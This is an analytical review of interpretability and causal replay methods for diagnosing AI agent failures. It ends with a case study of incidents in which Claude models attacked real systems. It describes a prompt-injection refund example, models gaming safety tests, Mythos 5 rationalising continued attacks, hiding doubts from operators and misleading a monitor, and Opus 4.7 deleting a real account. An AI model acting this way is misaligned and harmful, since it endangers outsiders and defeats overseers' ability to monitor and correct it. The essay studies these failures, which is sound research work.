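Some corrections may be unrelated to the cause of the error. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied models that missed medical emergencies in patients' messages. One model passes its computation through thousands of named medical concepts. Suppressing concepts related to the emergency corrected 17 of 85 missed cases, while suppressing random concepts corrected 26. Both interventions also made the model miss more than half of the emergencies it had correctly detected.

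Basu and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B, the model behind the web agent. A probe separated emergencies from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.98, yet the best steering corrected only 19 of 79 missed emergencies. The gap between detection and correction may be smaller than it looks, because the two groups came largely from different sources. Of the 144 emergencies, 132 were written by a doctor, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real patients' messages. A probe that only distinguished these two kinds of text would reach an AUC of about 0.83.

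### Claims that go further than their evidence

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that research on models' internals often has this problem. It uses Pearl's distinction between three levels of causal question: whether A and B occur together, whether changing A changes B, and whether changing A would have changed B in a particular case. Evidence at one level doesn't justify a claim at a higher one.

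The probe on the web agent's activations shows that they correlate with errors, which is the lowest level of evidence. The steering experiment shows that adding a direction changes how often the errors occur. Neither result shows that the model invented CarMax's search box because it had settled on a plan to search. Even evidence at the right level may fit several explanations, as the results of patching the action list did.

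Joshi and colleagues consider claims about particular cases very hard to verify. This seems too pessimistic for a program, because researchers can rerun it on the same prompt with one activation changed. Establishing what the changed activation represents is harder.

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues used language models to classify 185 claims from 50 papers. They found that 53.5% of the claims used wording that readers could take as stronger than the method justified. This figure depends heavily on how one interprets common verbs. Under the study's rules, "encodes" is a claim at the highest level, but in the checklist at the end of the paper, "X encodes Y" is a claim at the lowest. When the model that made the original classification repeated it with a fixed prompt, it found such wording in only 41.9% of claims. The study is therefore better evidence that the field's vocabulary is ambiguous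 than that half of the field's claims are exaggerated.

Their remedy is the checklist, where researchers state exactly what they measured, which level of evidence the method provides and which level the claim needs. If the claim needs stronger evidence than the method provides, researchers should do a stronger experiment or word the claim more weakly. They should also list the explanations they haven't ruled out, the variations they tested and the conditions to which the result applies.

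For the web agent, a claim written this way might be, "In Qwen2.5-7B, adding one direction at the start of the selector field replaced most invalid actions with listed ones. The effect was weaker in a second format, and the direction might represent the error, the format or both." *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) recommends choosing between such explanations by finding new data for which they predict different results. Changing the format was such a test, though it changed two things at once.

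### When a partial account is enough

Many researchers would reply that an incomplete explanation can still be useful. Nanda and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, credit the field's practical successes to "highly-incomplete but useful understanding". Their main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests. It had become better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. They could therefore see that the original result was misleading, even though they didn't know how the network recognises a test.

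Nanda and colleagues want researchers to measure progress on concrete tasks that stand in for the real goal, but they admit that such tasks can mislead. For example, a lie detector that responds only when a model writes that it should lie would do well on some tests but miss strategic deception. Joshi and colleagues similarly argue that success on a substitute task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out mechanisms that would pass that task and fail at the real one.

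The web agent's errors are a poor argument for partial explanations, because ordinary software can handle them better. An action is invalid exactly when it isn't on the list, so a few lines of code can catch every case and prompt the model to choose again. No comparable check works for some related errors. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) let agents enter web addresses directly, and 32% of those attempts led to links that didn't exist.

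Probes are more useful when a program can't easily check the action. Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, used activations to detect faulty tool calls as the model generated them, with up to 86.4% accuracy. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) reports that probes on middle layers can also detect kinds of tool-calling errors they weren't trained on. A probe can be useful even if the activations it reads don't cause the error, as long as they remain correlated with it.

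A correction has to meet a higher standard because it changes what the agent does, including when the agent was right. Developers can still use a correction they don't understand if they test it under the conditions in which the agent will work. For Aghzal and colleagues' vector, they would have to repeat the test after changing the prompt's format, and they can't yet tell which other changes would require a new test.

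## Replaying failed runs to find the step that decided the outcome

A customer sends a support agent a message with a hidden instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Issuing the refund does the harm, but the agent decided to do so one step earlier. Patching a single decision can't show which step in a long run decided its outcome, and *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses this example to introduce that problem.

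A developer can look for the step that decided the outcome by reading the run's log, or by restarting the run from different points to find out where the outcome can still change.

### Reading the log

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the usual test of log reading. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems in which several language-model agents work together. People marked the decisive error in each run, defined as the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. The best automatic method tested in the paper found the marked step in 14.2% of runs on average.

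Later methods do better, mainly on short runs. Of the runs, 126 come from teams of agents assembled by software and average 8.7 steps, while the other 58 come from hand-built teams and average 51.6. *ReCast* (2026) includes results for plain reading, in which a model judges the steps one by one. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) first turns the log into a graph and checks it for ten kinds of failure. In *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model reasons about which steps depended on which.

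| Method | Marked step found, software-built teams | Marked step found, hand-built teams |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reading, three recent models | 30–32% | 17–21% |
| Bi and colleagues, three models | 25–38% | 22–26% |
| DCFA, six models | 37–53% | 16–24% |

Even the best of these methods identifies the correct step in only about one in four of the long runs. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports better results than an earlier leading method on both parts of the collection, but its method is also much less accurate at identifying the step than the agent responsible.

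DCFA is a good example of how far a method can go without rerunning anything:

1. A language model marks every step that looks like a small deviation and gives a reason.
2. It draws an arrow from an earlier step to a later one if it judges that the later step needed the earlier one and that the earlier one was enough to bring it about.
3. It proposes a decisive error, using this graph and the correct answer to the task.
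4. A second model writes a corrected version of the run. It then estimates what the outcome would have been with the steps up to a certain point corrected and the rest as recorded, and searches along the arrows for the correction that helps most.

DCFA's last step leaves the later steps of the run unchanged, whereas in a real rerun the agents would respond to the corrected information. In one of the paper's cases, a web-browsing agent returns an incomplete description of an obscure programming language at step 8. The coordinating agent passes it on at step 9, and an assistant makes up an answer at step 12. DCFA picks step 12, which agrees with the human label, and judges that correcting step 8 would not have been enough. But nobody reran the system with the complete description. If the assistant made up an answer only because information was missing, correcting step 8 would have made the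 run succeed, and step 8 would be the decisive error by Who&When's definition.

The labels are also open to dispute. Bi and colleagues point out that a failure can start at one step, become visible at another and settle the outcome at a third. Who&When usually labels the step where the failure starts, and many of the GPT-5.1 answers marked wrong gave a later step in the same chain. Counting answers within three steps of the label as correct raises the accuracy of their method with GPT-4o from 32% to 78% on the shorter runs. This gain is less impressive than it sounds, because the resulting seven-step window covers most of a nine-step run. GPT-5.1 scored 79% under the same rule when it was shown the whole log at once.

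The main difficulty is that a log, like the observed runs in the grass-and-sand maze, contains only what happened, and better labels would not change that. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, cite a study that found failures to verify results in many failed runs, but also in many successful ones.

Lyu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *CAM*, compared reading failed runs with rerunning them. They examined 100 failures of MetaGPT, in which agents with roles such as product manager write software together. They traced 83 of these failures to mistakes in intermediate documents, corrected the mistakes by hand and ran the system again, which fixed 78. When GPT-4o read the intermediate documents and faulty code of 100 failures, it identified the cause in 41% of cases. The comparison favours rerunning, but some of the 78 might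 have succeeded on a second attempt without the corrections. Someone who knows what the program should do may also write part of the solution into the correction.

### Redrawing one decision at a time

Shah's software, also called Causal Agent Replay, treats a run as a causal model:

τ = [s₀, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ), y]

At step k, the agent's state sₖ consists of its instructions, its tool descriptions and the history so far. The model samples an action aₖ from its probabilities for that state, and a tool returns an observation oₖ. When the run ends, a developer-supplied function scores the outcome y between 0 and 1.

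The software can intervene on a step in five ways.

| Intervention | What changes | Possible use in the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| do_resample | The agent chooses its action again from the same state | Let it decide about the refund again |
| do_action | The analyst chooses the action | Make it pass the request to a person |
| do_observation | The analyst replaces a tool's result | Change the order's status |
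| do_context | The analyst edits the history | Delete the hidden sentence |
| do_policy | Another model takes over from this step | Test whether a different model also refunds |

After each intervention, the agent makes all later decisions afresh. The software does this rerun many times and reports the share of bad outcomes with a confidence interval.

The software searches for the decisive step with do_resample, which adapts Macar and colleagues' resampling of sentences to whole actions. For each step k, it keeps the earlier actions as recorded, lets the agent choose action k again and continues to the end of the run. It then compares the share of reruns that end badly with the original run's bad outcome.

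The difficulty is that redrawing an early step also redraws every later one. Suppose that the support agent falls for the hidden sentence 60% of the time, that it always carries out its decision, and that its order lookup doesn't affect the refund. These invented numbers would give the following results.

| Rerun from | Reruns ending in a wrongful refund |
|---|---|
| Looking up the order | 60% |
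| Deciding | 60% |
| Issuing the refund | 100% |
| Writing the confirmation | 100% |

The lookup has nothing to do with the failure, but rerunning from it prevents the refund 40% of the time because the agent then gets to decide again. The software measures a total effect, so a large effect can't show which step is responsible. Shah therefore picks the last step where deciding again still prevents the failure, meaning the last step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. In the table, this is the decision to refund, after which the agent is committed to the outcome.

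The result depends on how many reruns the analyst does. If the agent backed out at the last moment in 5% of reruns, 20 reruns would probably not establish this, but 1,000 would. With 1,000 reruns, the analyst would therefore identify the refund call as the decisive step instead of the decision, although the agent was the same. It may be better to report the whole curve of rescue rates, or to require a minimum rescue rate.

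The rule also finds nothing if the agent makes the same mistake every time. If our agent fell for the hidden sentence in every rerun, all four rows would show 100%, and the analyst would have to use do_action to supply a better decision. Who&When's definition also assumes such a correction, but it selects the earliest step where one could rescue the run, so the two definitions can select different steps given the same facts.

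### A run that recovers more often from later steps

A case in *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) shows the effect of redrawing later steps in an actual agent. The benchmark simulates the back office of an online shop. In one 44-step run, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and write to them. The final check found only one fault, a missing or incomplete email. The agent had sent that email at step 43, after issuing the refunds.

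The researchers kept the recorded actions up to a chosen step and let the agent continue five times from there. It succeeded in none of the five reruns after step 34, in three after step 42, and in one when they also kept the faulty email. With five reruns each, the differences could be due to chance. They could also plausibly arise because an agent that restarts after step 34 has to issue several refunds again and may get one wrong this time, while one that restarts after step 42 only has to write the email.

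This is a reason to prefer the last step that offers a rescue over the step with the largest effect or the first one with any effect. It also means an analyst can't reliably find that step by testing the middle of the run, discarding half, and repeating, because the chance of rescue can rise as well as fall. Here, a test after step 34 would have wrongly suggested that the agent had already lost its chance.

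### When a failure needs two mistakes

Some runs fail only because two steps both go wrong. For example, an agent might misread a limit on refunds, and a second agent that should check the amount might miss the error. If we replay the run with one mistake corrected and the other kept in place, the corrected step looks fully responsible, because fixing either mistake prevents the failure. But if we let the agents redo the other step, they usually get it right, so the run usually succeeds whether or not we correct the step we're testing, and that step looks nearly irrelevant.

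The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides responsibility in such cases. Imagine that we start with every step free to vary and then fix the steps one by one at their recorded actions. Each time we fix a step, the chance of failure may change. A step's Shapley value is the average change when we fix it, taken over all possible orders of fixing the steps. If v(S) is the chance of failure with the set of steps S fixed, this is

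φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where S contains the steps that come before i in the order. The values add up to the chance of failure with everything fixed minus the chance with nothing fixed.

Suppose that each of the two steps goes wrong with probability 0.3 when redrawn, independently of the other.

| Steps fixed at their recorded mistakes | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
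| Neither | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
| First only | 0.30 |
| Second only | 0.30 |
| Both | 1.00 |

Fixing the first mistake adds 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21 if we fix it before the second, and 1.00 − 0.30 = 0.70 if we fix it after. The average is 0.455. The second mistake has the same average, and the two averages sum to 0.91, the total gain from fixing both mistakes (1.00 − 0.09).

Shah tested the software on a case of this kind, with a true total of 0.91. It returned 0.44 and 0.45 for the two mistakes and a value close to zero for a third step that played no part. Rerunning from the first mistake lowers the chance of failure by 0.91, because the agents redo both steps, and rerunning from the second lowers it by 0.70. These effects add up to 1.61, far more than the true total. The last-step rule would select only the second mistake.

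In the refund case, however, the Shapley value gives the decision and the refund call equal credit, although the call only carried out the decision. With neither fixed, the chance of a wrongful refund is 0.6. Fixing the decision raises it to 1. Fixing only the call also raises it to 1, because the software then issues the refund even if the agent has just decided against it. Each therefore gets a value of 0.2. The last-step rule handles a decision and its execution correctly, but it misses one of two joint mistakes, whereas the Shapley value credits both. An analyst who doesn't know which kind of failure they have should apply both methods and look at the steps themselves.

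Exact Shapley values also require a lot of computation. A run of 20 steps has more than a million possible sets of fixed steps, so the software samples random orders and reports confidence intervals.

Shah validated both calculations only on small synthetic models with a planted answer. In one, the middle of three steps decided the outcome, and the last-step rule found it. These tests show that the software does the intended calculation, but not how often a real run has a clear point of commitment. Joint causes seem to be common in practice. In 78.8% of cases in the programming systems that Lyu and colleagues studied, the choice of programming language affected correctness only together with some other change.

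### CausalFlow: looking for a correction that works

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) replaces each step of a failed run with corrected versions. A language model proposes three small corrections per step, and the step counts as causally responsible if at least one of them turns the failure into a success. The method keeps the successful correction that changes the step least.

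They tried this on four benchmarks: school mathematics (GSM8K), short Python programs (MBPP), questions that require web searches (SealQA Hard) and medical questions that require browsing (MedBrowseComp).

| Benchmark | Failed runs | Repaired | How the method determined the new outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 330 | 173 (52.4%) | A model predicted it |
| MBPP | 488 | 201 (41.2%) | The program ran |
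| SealQA Hard | 146 | 32 (21.9%) | A model predicted it |
| MedBrowseComp | 335 | 149 (44.5%) | A model predicted it |

In total, the method repaired 555 of 1,299 failures, or 42.7%. (The MBPP counts contain an error, since 523 successes and 488 failures can't add up to the stated 947 problems.)

Only the Python repairs clearly rest on real execution. Bonagiri and colleagues checked samples of the accepted repairs by hand and, excluding unclear cases, found that 2 of 22 were wrong on SealQA Hard and 4 of 29 on MedBrowseComp. These error rates are moderate, but the model that wrote the corrections also saw the right answer, though it was told not to use it directly. Without the answer, the share of successful proposals fell from 63% to 41% on SealQA Hard and from 65% to 59% on MedBrowseComp, but did not fall on the other two benchmarks.

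Seeing the answer affects attribution as well as repair, because a model that knows the answer can steer almost any step towards it, including a step that contained no mistake. A successful correction therefore shows only that changing the step could have rescued the run, not that the step caused the failure.

The paper's most interesting claim is that failures are usually local. In a large fraction of the failed runs, only one to three steps counted as responsible. If this is right, developers can often fix a failure without redesigning the agent. But the paper doesn't give the fraction, and one of its follow-up tests suggests the opposite for mathematics. With five proposals per step, 615 of 825 steps from 100 failed runs had at least two successful corrections, or about six steps per run. The same test covered only 1.4 to 2.5 steps per run on the other benchmarks. Those lower numbers fit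 the claim, but a Python run in this setup has few steps that could be responsible, because it consists of little more than some reasoning, a generated program and a test.

Finding the responsible step is also not always the best way to repair a run. On the Python problems, a simpler method that let the model criticise and rewrite its whole answer repaired 80.3% of failures, though its edits were larger. On GSM8K, CausalFlow's repairs raised accuracy from 75.0% to 88.1%, but the same model also scored 88.1% without the structured log that CausalFlow requires.

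### Subtracting the runs that would have recovered anyway

None of these repair rates accounts for luck. Canale and Soulis control for it by restoring the run twice at the chosen step, once with the proposed action and once with the agent's original action. The same agent then continues five times from each version. The score is the difference between the two success rates, so recoveries that would have happened without the diagnosis don't count towards it.

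Thirteen recent models were asked to diagnose 62 failures and propose one replacement action for each. The agents tended to repeat these failures, but replaying an agent's own action at a random step still led to success in 27.7% of continuations. The best diagnoser, Grok 4.7, improved the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the control, but the differences between models were too small to rank them. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model.

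In the run with the faulty email, nine models replaced the email, and the agent then succeeded in at least four of five continuations, compared with one in the control. Two models went back to step 34 and made the agent look up a particular order. It then succeeded three times, compared with none in the control. A single action could therefore help at two or more points in the run, so there may not have been one decisive step. Another model changed the amount of the last refund, and the agent failed all five times, although it had succeeded three times without the change.

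Agreement with other models was a poor predictor of how well a model repaired the runs. GPT-6 Astra picked the step that other models chose most often in 87% of cases, the highest rate of any model, but ranked eighth in repairing the runs. This may be partly because a repair also requires knowing what to do at that step. A benchmark that scores only agreement would not measure whether a model can repair a run, and it would reward models for sharing each other's mistakes.

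### What a replay needs

Replaying a run with real tools would repeat side effects such as refunds, so Shah uses imitation tools and leaves real tools with side effects out of scope. An imitation tool has to respond sensibly to actions the agent never took in the original run, so a recording of the old responses isn't enough. Canale and Soulis avoid this problem by simulating the whole shop, and they check that each restored run reproduces every recorded observation exactly.

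That check is worth making even when the saved state looks complete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools fail at random, then restored each one into a new process with the original random seed. The continuation differed from the original run for 9 of the 24 states when the failure rate was 5%, and for 20 of them when it was 20%. The saved state didn't include how many random numbers the program had already used, so the restored program started the random sequence again from the beginning. Five restored copies always agreed with one another, so comparing copies would not have revealed the error. Saving the position in the sequence removed all the differences.

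This experiment used a fixed program in place of a language model, and the final result of the task never changed, so we don't know how often such errors would mislead an analyst. Models that run on a provider's servers can also give different answers to the same prompt, even on their most predictable setting. Shah recommends measuring how often a replay reproduces the recorded actions. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that the paper gives no such figure for its own replays.

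The last-step rule is also sensitive to scoring errors. Suppose a language model judges the outcomes and mistakes 5% of failures for successes. Rerunning from any step, even the polite confirmation at the end, then appears to have a small chance of rescuing the run. With enough reruns, this chance becomes statistically significant and the rule picks the final step. A fixed check, such as whether money left the account, avoids this.

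Replaying long runs takes a lot of computation. The failures in Canale and Soulis' collection average 66 steps. Fifty reruns from every step of such a run would take 3,300 partial runs, or roughly as much computation as 1,700 complete ones. CausalFlow's experiments cost only about $130 altogether, partly because a model predicted most of the outcomes. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) avoids full reruns because later steps may diverge for reasons unrelated to the change under test. Its method instead edits the agent's context at the decision in question.

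Another way to save money is to use replay only to produce training data. *AgenTracer* describes a method that labels failed runs by replaying them and by inserting known faults, then trains a small model to find the decisive step from the log alone. Each later diagnosis is cheap because it needs no replay, but it remains a prediction until someone tests it by replaying the run.

### From a decisive step to a mechanism

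If the last-step rule picks the decision to refund as the decisive step, the developer knows where in the run to look, but several chains of mechanisms could pass through that step. The agent may have taken the hidden sentence for an instruction from the company, it may have believed that the customer deserved a refund, or it may grant most refund requests.

An analyst can investigate this by combining the replay with the earlier experiments on instructions. They restore the run to just before the decision, delete the hidden sentence and have the agent make the decision many times. If the rate of wrongful refunds fell from 60% to near zero, the sentence would be part of the cause. If it stayed at 60%, the agent's general readiness to refund would be a more likely cause.

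Pakhomov and Nijkamp list other ways an analyst could change the history at a restored step, such as repairing an earlier error, inserting a new one, or replacing the history with harmless text of the same length. The most useful change here may be to keep the words but alter who appears to have written them. In an experiment they cite, models openly corrected a wrong claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it seemed to come from a user, a tool or a stored memory than when it appeared as their own earlier thought. For the support agent, the analyst could clearly mark the hidden sentence as the customer's words. If refunds then dropped, that would suggest the agent had mistaken the sentence for a company instruction.

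Such edits have to match the state of the restored environment. If an earlier mistake has already changed the customer's account and the analyst deletes that mistake from the history, the agent's record won't match what its tools report. The agent may then react to the mismatch, so the analyst would have to restart the run from before the mistake instead.

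## Several methods applied to one real incident: why Claude Mythos 5 kept going

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of several incidents in which its models had attacked real computer systems. To investigate the worst one, Anthropic's researchers used most of the methods described so far. They read the model's written reasoning, replayed the run with edited evidence, questioned the model at many points and examined its activations.

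Anthropic had told Claude Mythos 5, one of its most capable models, that a security exercise would take place in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The model published a harmful software package on a public site, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of those systems leaked login details, which the model then used to enter a real company's database.

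Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), attributed Mythos 5's decision to keep going to a mistaken belief. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic took this at face value. The company called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs the test.

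Six weeks later, Anthropic withdrew that reading and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on what the model said. It instead attributed the behaviour to biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and to recklessness, meaning that it was willing to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

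The right fix depends on which diagnosis is correct. If Mythos 5 made an honest mistake, closing the connection or describing it correctly in the prompt would solve most of the problem. If it adjusts its reasoning to suit the task, it will probably find other excuses in other settings, so the company has to change how it trains the model.

Both diagnoses involve the same chain, from evidence that the internet was real to the model's stated belief to its action. In July, Anthropic in effect assumed that the link from belief to action worked, and that a model that knew the internet was real would therefore have stopped.

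### From the evidence to the stated belief

To test the first link, the researchers showed the output of each action in the run to a fresh copy of Mythos 5 that had none of the run's history. The copies judged 79% of these outputs to come from real systems. During the run itself, the model's reasoning clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet for only three actions, about 1% of the total. It described the output as part of the simulation for 72% of actions and didn't raise the question for the other 27%.

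The fresh copies had to answer the question, while the model in the run could ignore it, but this difference explains little of the gap. If we count only the actions where the model took a position, the share it judged real rises to just 1.5%.

More seriously, the missing history contained a good reason for doubt, since the prompt had ruled out internet access. A well-made simulation produces realistic outputs, so a careful reader who trusts the prompt should discount them. Anthropic had made the same point in July. A fairer comparison would use a copy that has read the prompt but hasn't spent hours on the attack.

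The researchers came closer to this by pausing the run at many points and asking the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Evidence that the internet was real kept accumulating, so an unbiased reader should have said yes more and more often, but Mythos 5 said yes less often. It acknowledged a possible real effect in about 88% of answers shortly after it decided to publish the package, around action 70 of 1,881. This fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when it published the package, around action 1,400. The prompt was the same throughout, so it can't explain the decline.

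The answers also changed sharply at two points where the software replaced the model's long history with a summary. Acknowledgements fell to near zero after the first summary and rose to about 40% after the second. A summary doesn't change anything outside the model, so the stated belief must have depended partly on how the model's record described the situation.

### From the stated belief to the action

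For the second link, the researchers went back to action 67, where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan. They edited the preceding output to include more signs of a real system, such as genuine certificate details, or more signs of a fake one. They then let the model continue for five turns.

| Edit to the preceding output | Model said the target might be real | Model acted outside the exercise |
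|---|---|---|
| None | about 11% | about 45% |
| More signs of a real system | 88% | about 45% |
| More signs of a fake system | almost never | about 45% |

The edit greatly changed what the model said but hardly affected its actions. In one continuation, the model wrote that it was looking at either the real package index or a very complete simulation, and that it was proceeding regardless. Starting earlier, at action 58, gave a similar result. Rates of action were between 74% and 89%, and the evidence had no clear effect on them.

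Suppose the researchers missed a real effect, in which the evidence lowered the rate of action by 10 percentage points, and did so only by changing the stated belief. The edit changed that belief in about 77% of continuations, so the average effect in those continuations would have been 10 / 0.77, or about 13 points. That would be far too small to support the July account, on which doubt should have stopped most attacks.

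But the model's belief may still have mattered. The edit moved Mythos 5 from saying that the target was simulated to saying that it might be real, so the experiment tested the second link only over that range. In another version, the researchers added a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. The model then never used its original route to publish the package. In 22% of continuations, it looked for a simulated place to publish it instead, which it would have had no reason to do if it made no difference to the model whether the target was real.

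A threshold would produce this pattern. Suppose the model goes ahead unless it is at least 90% sure that the target is real. Evidence that raises its estimate from 5% to 60% would change what it writes without stopping it, while a direct statement that the target is real would stop it by raising the estimate to 99%. Belief would then be a cause of the action, but the model would still be reckless, because it would accept a 60% chance of attacking strangers.

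The drive to finish the task may instead cause the action, with the model writing whatever justification the evidence still permits. The explicit line would then work because it rules out any such justification. A test could separate the two explanations by telling the model that the host is certainly real but hinting that its owner may have joined the exercise. The model should usually stop if it does so whenever a host seems likely enough to be real, but it should use the hint to justify continuing if the drive to finish causes the action.

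Besides changing the model's belief, the explicit line may also have worked partly as an instruction, because a message that specifically says a host is not part of the exercise sounds like a warning to leave it alone.

The researchers set the stated belief directly for another model, an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. It had broken into another outside system and stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. Anthropic had presented this in July as a sign that newer models respond more appropriately. When the researchers replayed the run from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of continuations, so its stopping in the original run was largely luck.

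They then wrote the beginning of the model's next piece of reasoning themselves. The model backed off every time when this opening asserted that the situation was real, never when it asserted that the internet was simulated, and in 14% of cases when it was neutral. So a written belief can control the action completely, at least in this model, but the model almost never wrote such a sentence on its own. The assessment reports no such test for Mythos 5, though it would have been the most direct check of the second link.

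### The pull of a plan already under way

The researchers suspected that Mythos 5 continued largely because it had already started. They inserted a user message limiting the scope to the systems named in the task, and varied how many turns the model took between this message and the next action.

| Turns between the reminder and the action | Model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
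| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

They call this a momentum effect and found it in the other two incidents they examined closely. If they are right, the course of action so far is a confounder, since it influences both how the model interprets new evidence and what it does next.

The table also fits a simpler explanation, that a message loses influence as other text follows it. One could test this by replacing the attack steps after the reminder with the same amount of neutral text. If the model still stopped in about 40% of cases, distance alone would explain the drop. The model may also take the intervening turns as a sign that it has already decided the reminder doesn't apply.

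Mythos 5 and the research model had been working on tasks that they couldn't finish as intended, or at least hadn't managed to. When the researchers told the research model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, it always ended the task within four turns of losing its assigned target. The option had less effect later, after the model had deliberated about whether the internet was real. At that point, it ended the task within ten turns in only 40% of cases. The lack of an accepted way to give up therefore seems to have been part of the cause, and a developer can fix that without changing the model's beliefs about the internet.

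### Opus 4.7 knew the target was real

In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, attacked a real company that had nearly the same name as its fictional target. It downloaded users' data and deleted an account. Unlike Mythos 5, it wrote plainly that the website and its users were real. When the researchers questioned it at various points in the attack, in 89% of its answers it said the company was real, and in 75% it said it was authorised to access the system.

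If Opus 4.7 already believed that the target was real, more evidence of this should have no effect, but evidence about permission might have one, so the researchers tested both kinds.

| Addition to the run | Only read pages or data | Tried to change data, get past a login or scan the system | Any action against the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| Record showing a business registered years ago | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
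| Notice on the site that access is not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| Message from the user prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These percentages are consistent with 48 continuations per row. If that was the sample size, the business record lowered the total only from 33 to 32, while the notice lowered it to 11. The difference in effect between the two kinds of evidence is too large to be chance.

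Opus 4.7's decision therefore seems to have depended on a belief that it had permission. It reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise because the website was reachable and the name matched. But it rarely checked this assumption, and its reasoning questioned ownership or permission in only 1.5% of replays. When asked what the system was, it gave an average probability of 25% that it belonged to an unrelated real company. So this model too was prepared to take a considerable risk of harming outsiders.

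A clear list of permitted systems in the prompt might have prevented this attack, but a truthful statement that the internet was real probably would not have. The experiments don't show that permission matters to Opus 4.7 but not to Mythos 5. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of cases right after a reminder about scope. Both models obeyed a direct instruction, which an agent can do without any belief about permission. The notice on the website is more informative because it didn't come from the user, but nobody reports showing Mythos 5 a comparable one.

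### What the questions and the activations added

Follow-up questions gave the researchers some reason to doubt that Mythos 5's confidence was sincere. The model acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when they described the answer as a private note that operators wouldn't read, compared with 13% otherwise. The model may hold back doubts when it expects people to read its answers, or the offer of privacy may itself have prompted it to confess.

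When Mythos 5 did admit some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or reduced what it was doing in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that the target was real at 5%, then called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2%.

The model may have no settled estimate and produce a new one each time, so Anthropic goes too far in arguing that at least one of two contradictory answers can't be an honest report of the model's beliefs. The direction of the change is more informative, because the model moved towards the answer that allowed it to continue even though the question contained no new evidence about the internet.

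The answers also depend heavily on how and when one asks. The 88% acknowledgement rate came from asking shortly after Mythos 5 committed to its plan. In replays that stopped just before the commitment, a similar question produced acknowledgements in only 10% of cases, or 17% with added evidence that the system was real. Perhaps the commitment made the possible harm more obvious, but differences in wording could also explain much of the gap.

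The researchers read activations with two tools. A natural language autoencoder describes activations in sentences, and the template lens measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually precede a given word. In 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated, the autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the environment was real. In sentences where Mythos 5 called the environment simulated, the template lens found signs of words like "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control.

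These results are consistent with the model having doubts that it doesn't write down, but less interesting causes would also produce them. Most of the incoming text looked real, so we should expect some trace of that in the activations, and the earlier probe experiments showed that a network can carry information without using it. The word "real" is also ambiguous. In one description, a real payment page had loaded, which might only mean that the page worked. It would help to know how often the tool produces such descriptions when the environment is simulated.

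The descriptions also contained signs of rationalisation in 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless. The researchers acknowledge that a phrase such as "building a justification for continuing" may just summarise what the model was writing. They tried to rule this out for the research model. They found such signs in 10 of 210 answers that argued for continuing, and in none where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. But if the second group was only the 15 answers left over from the same question, it would contain no such signs about half the time even at the same rate of 10 in 210.

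### Which method to believe

Anthropic trusts the written reasoning and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It is less sure of resampling and activation readings, which are sensitive to technical details and can be interpreted in more ways. It considers its activation results inconclusive by themselves.

This ranking does not fit well with the company's own experience. The company reached its July diagnosis by trusting the written reasoning, and the edited replays gave the clearest reason to revise it. Only the edits changed a step between the evidence and the action, so they deserve more weight than the model's own account on a question about causes. The written reasoning still helped by showing that the question of a simulation was worth testing.

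The written reasoning can also mislead other readers. One of the company's monitoring systems, based on a language model, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when its input included the reasoning, but about 50% when the researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results. The rate was evidently so low with the reasoning included because the reasoning claimed that everything was simulated.

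The replays also have weaknesses. They start in the middle of a run, after the model has taken steps towards the attack, so they partly measure its tendency to continue. In the longer continuations, another Claude model made up the outside systems' responses and may have revealed that they were not real.

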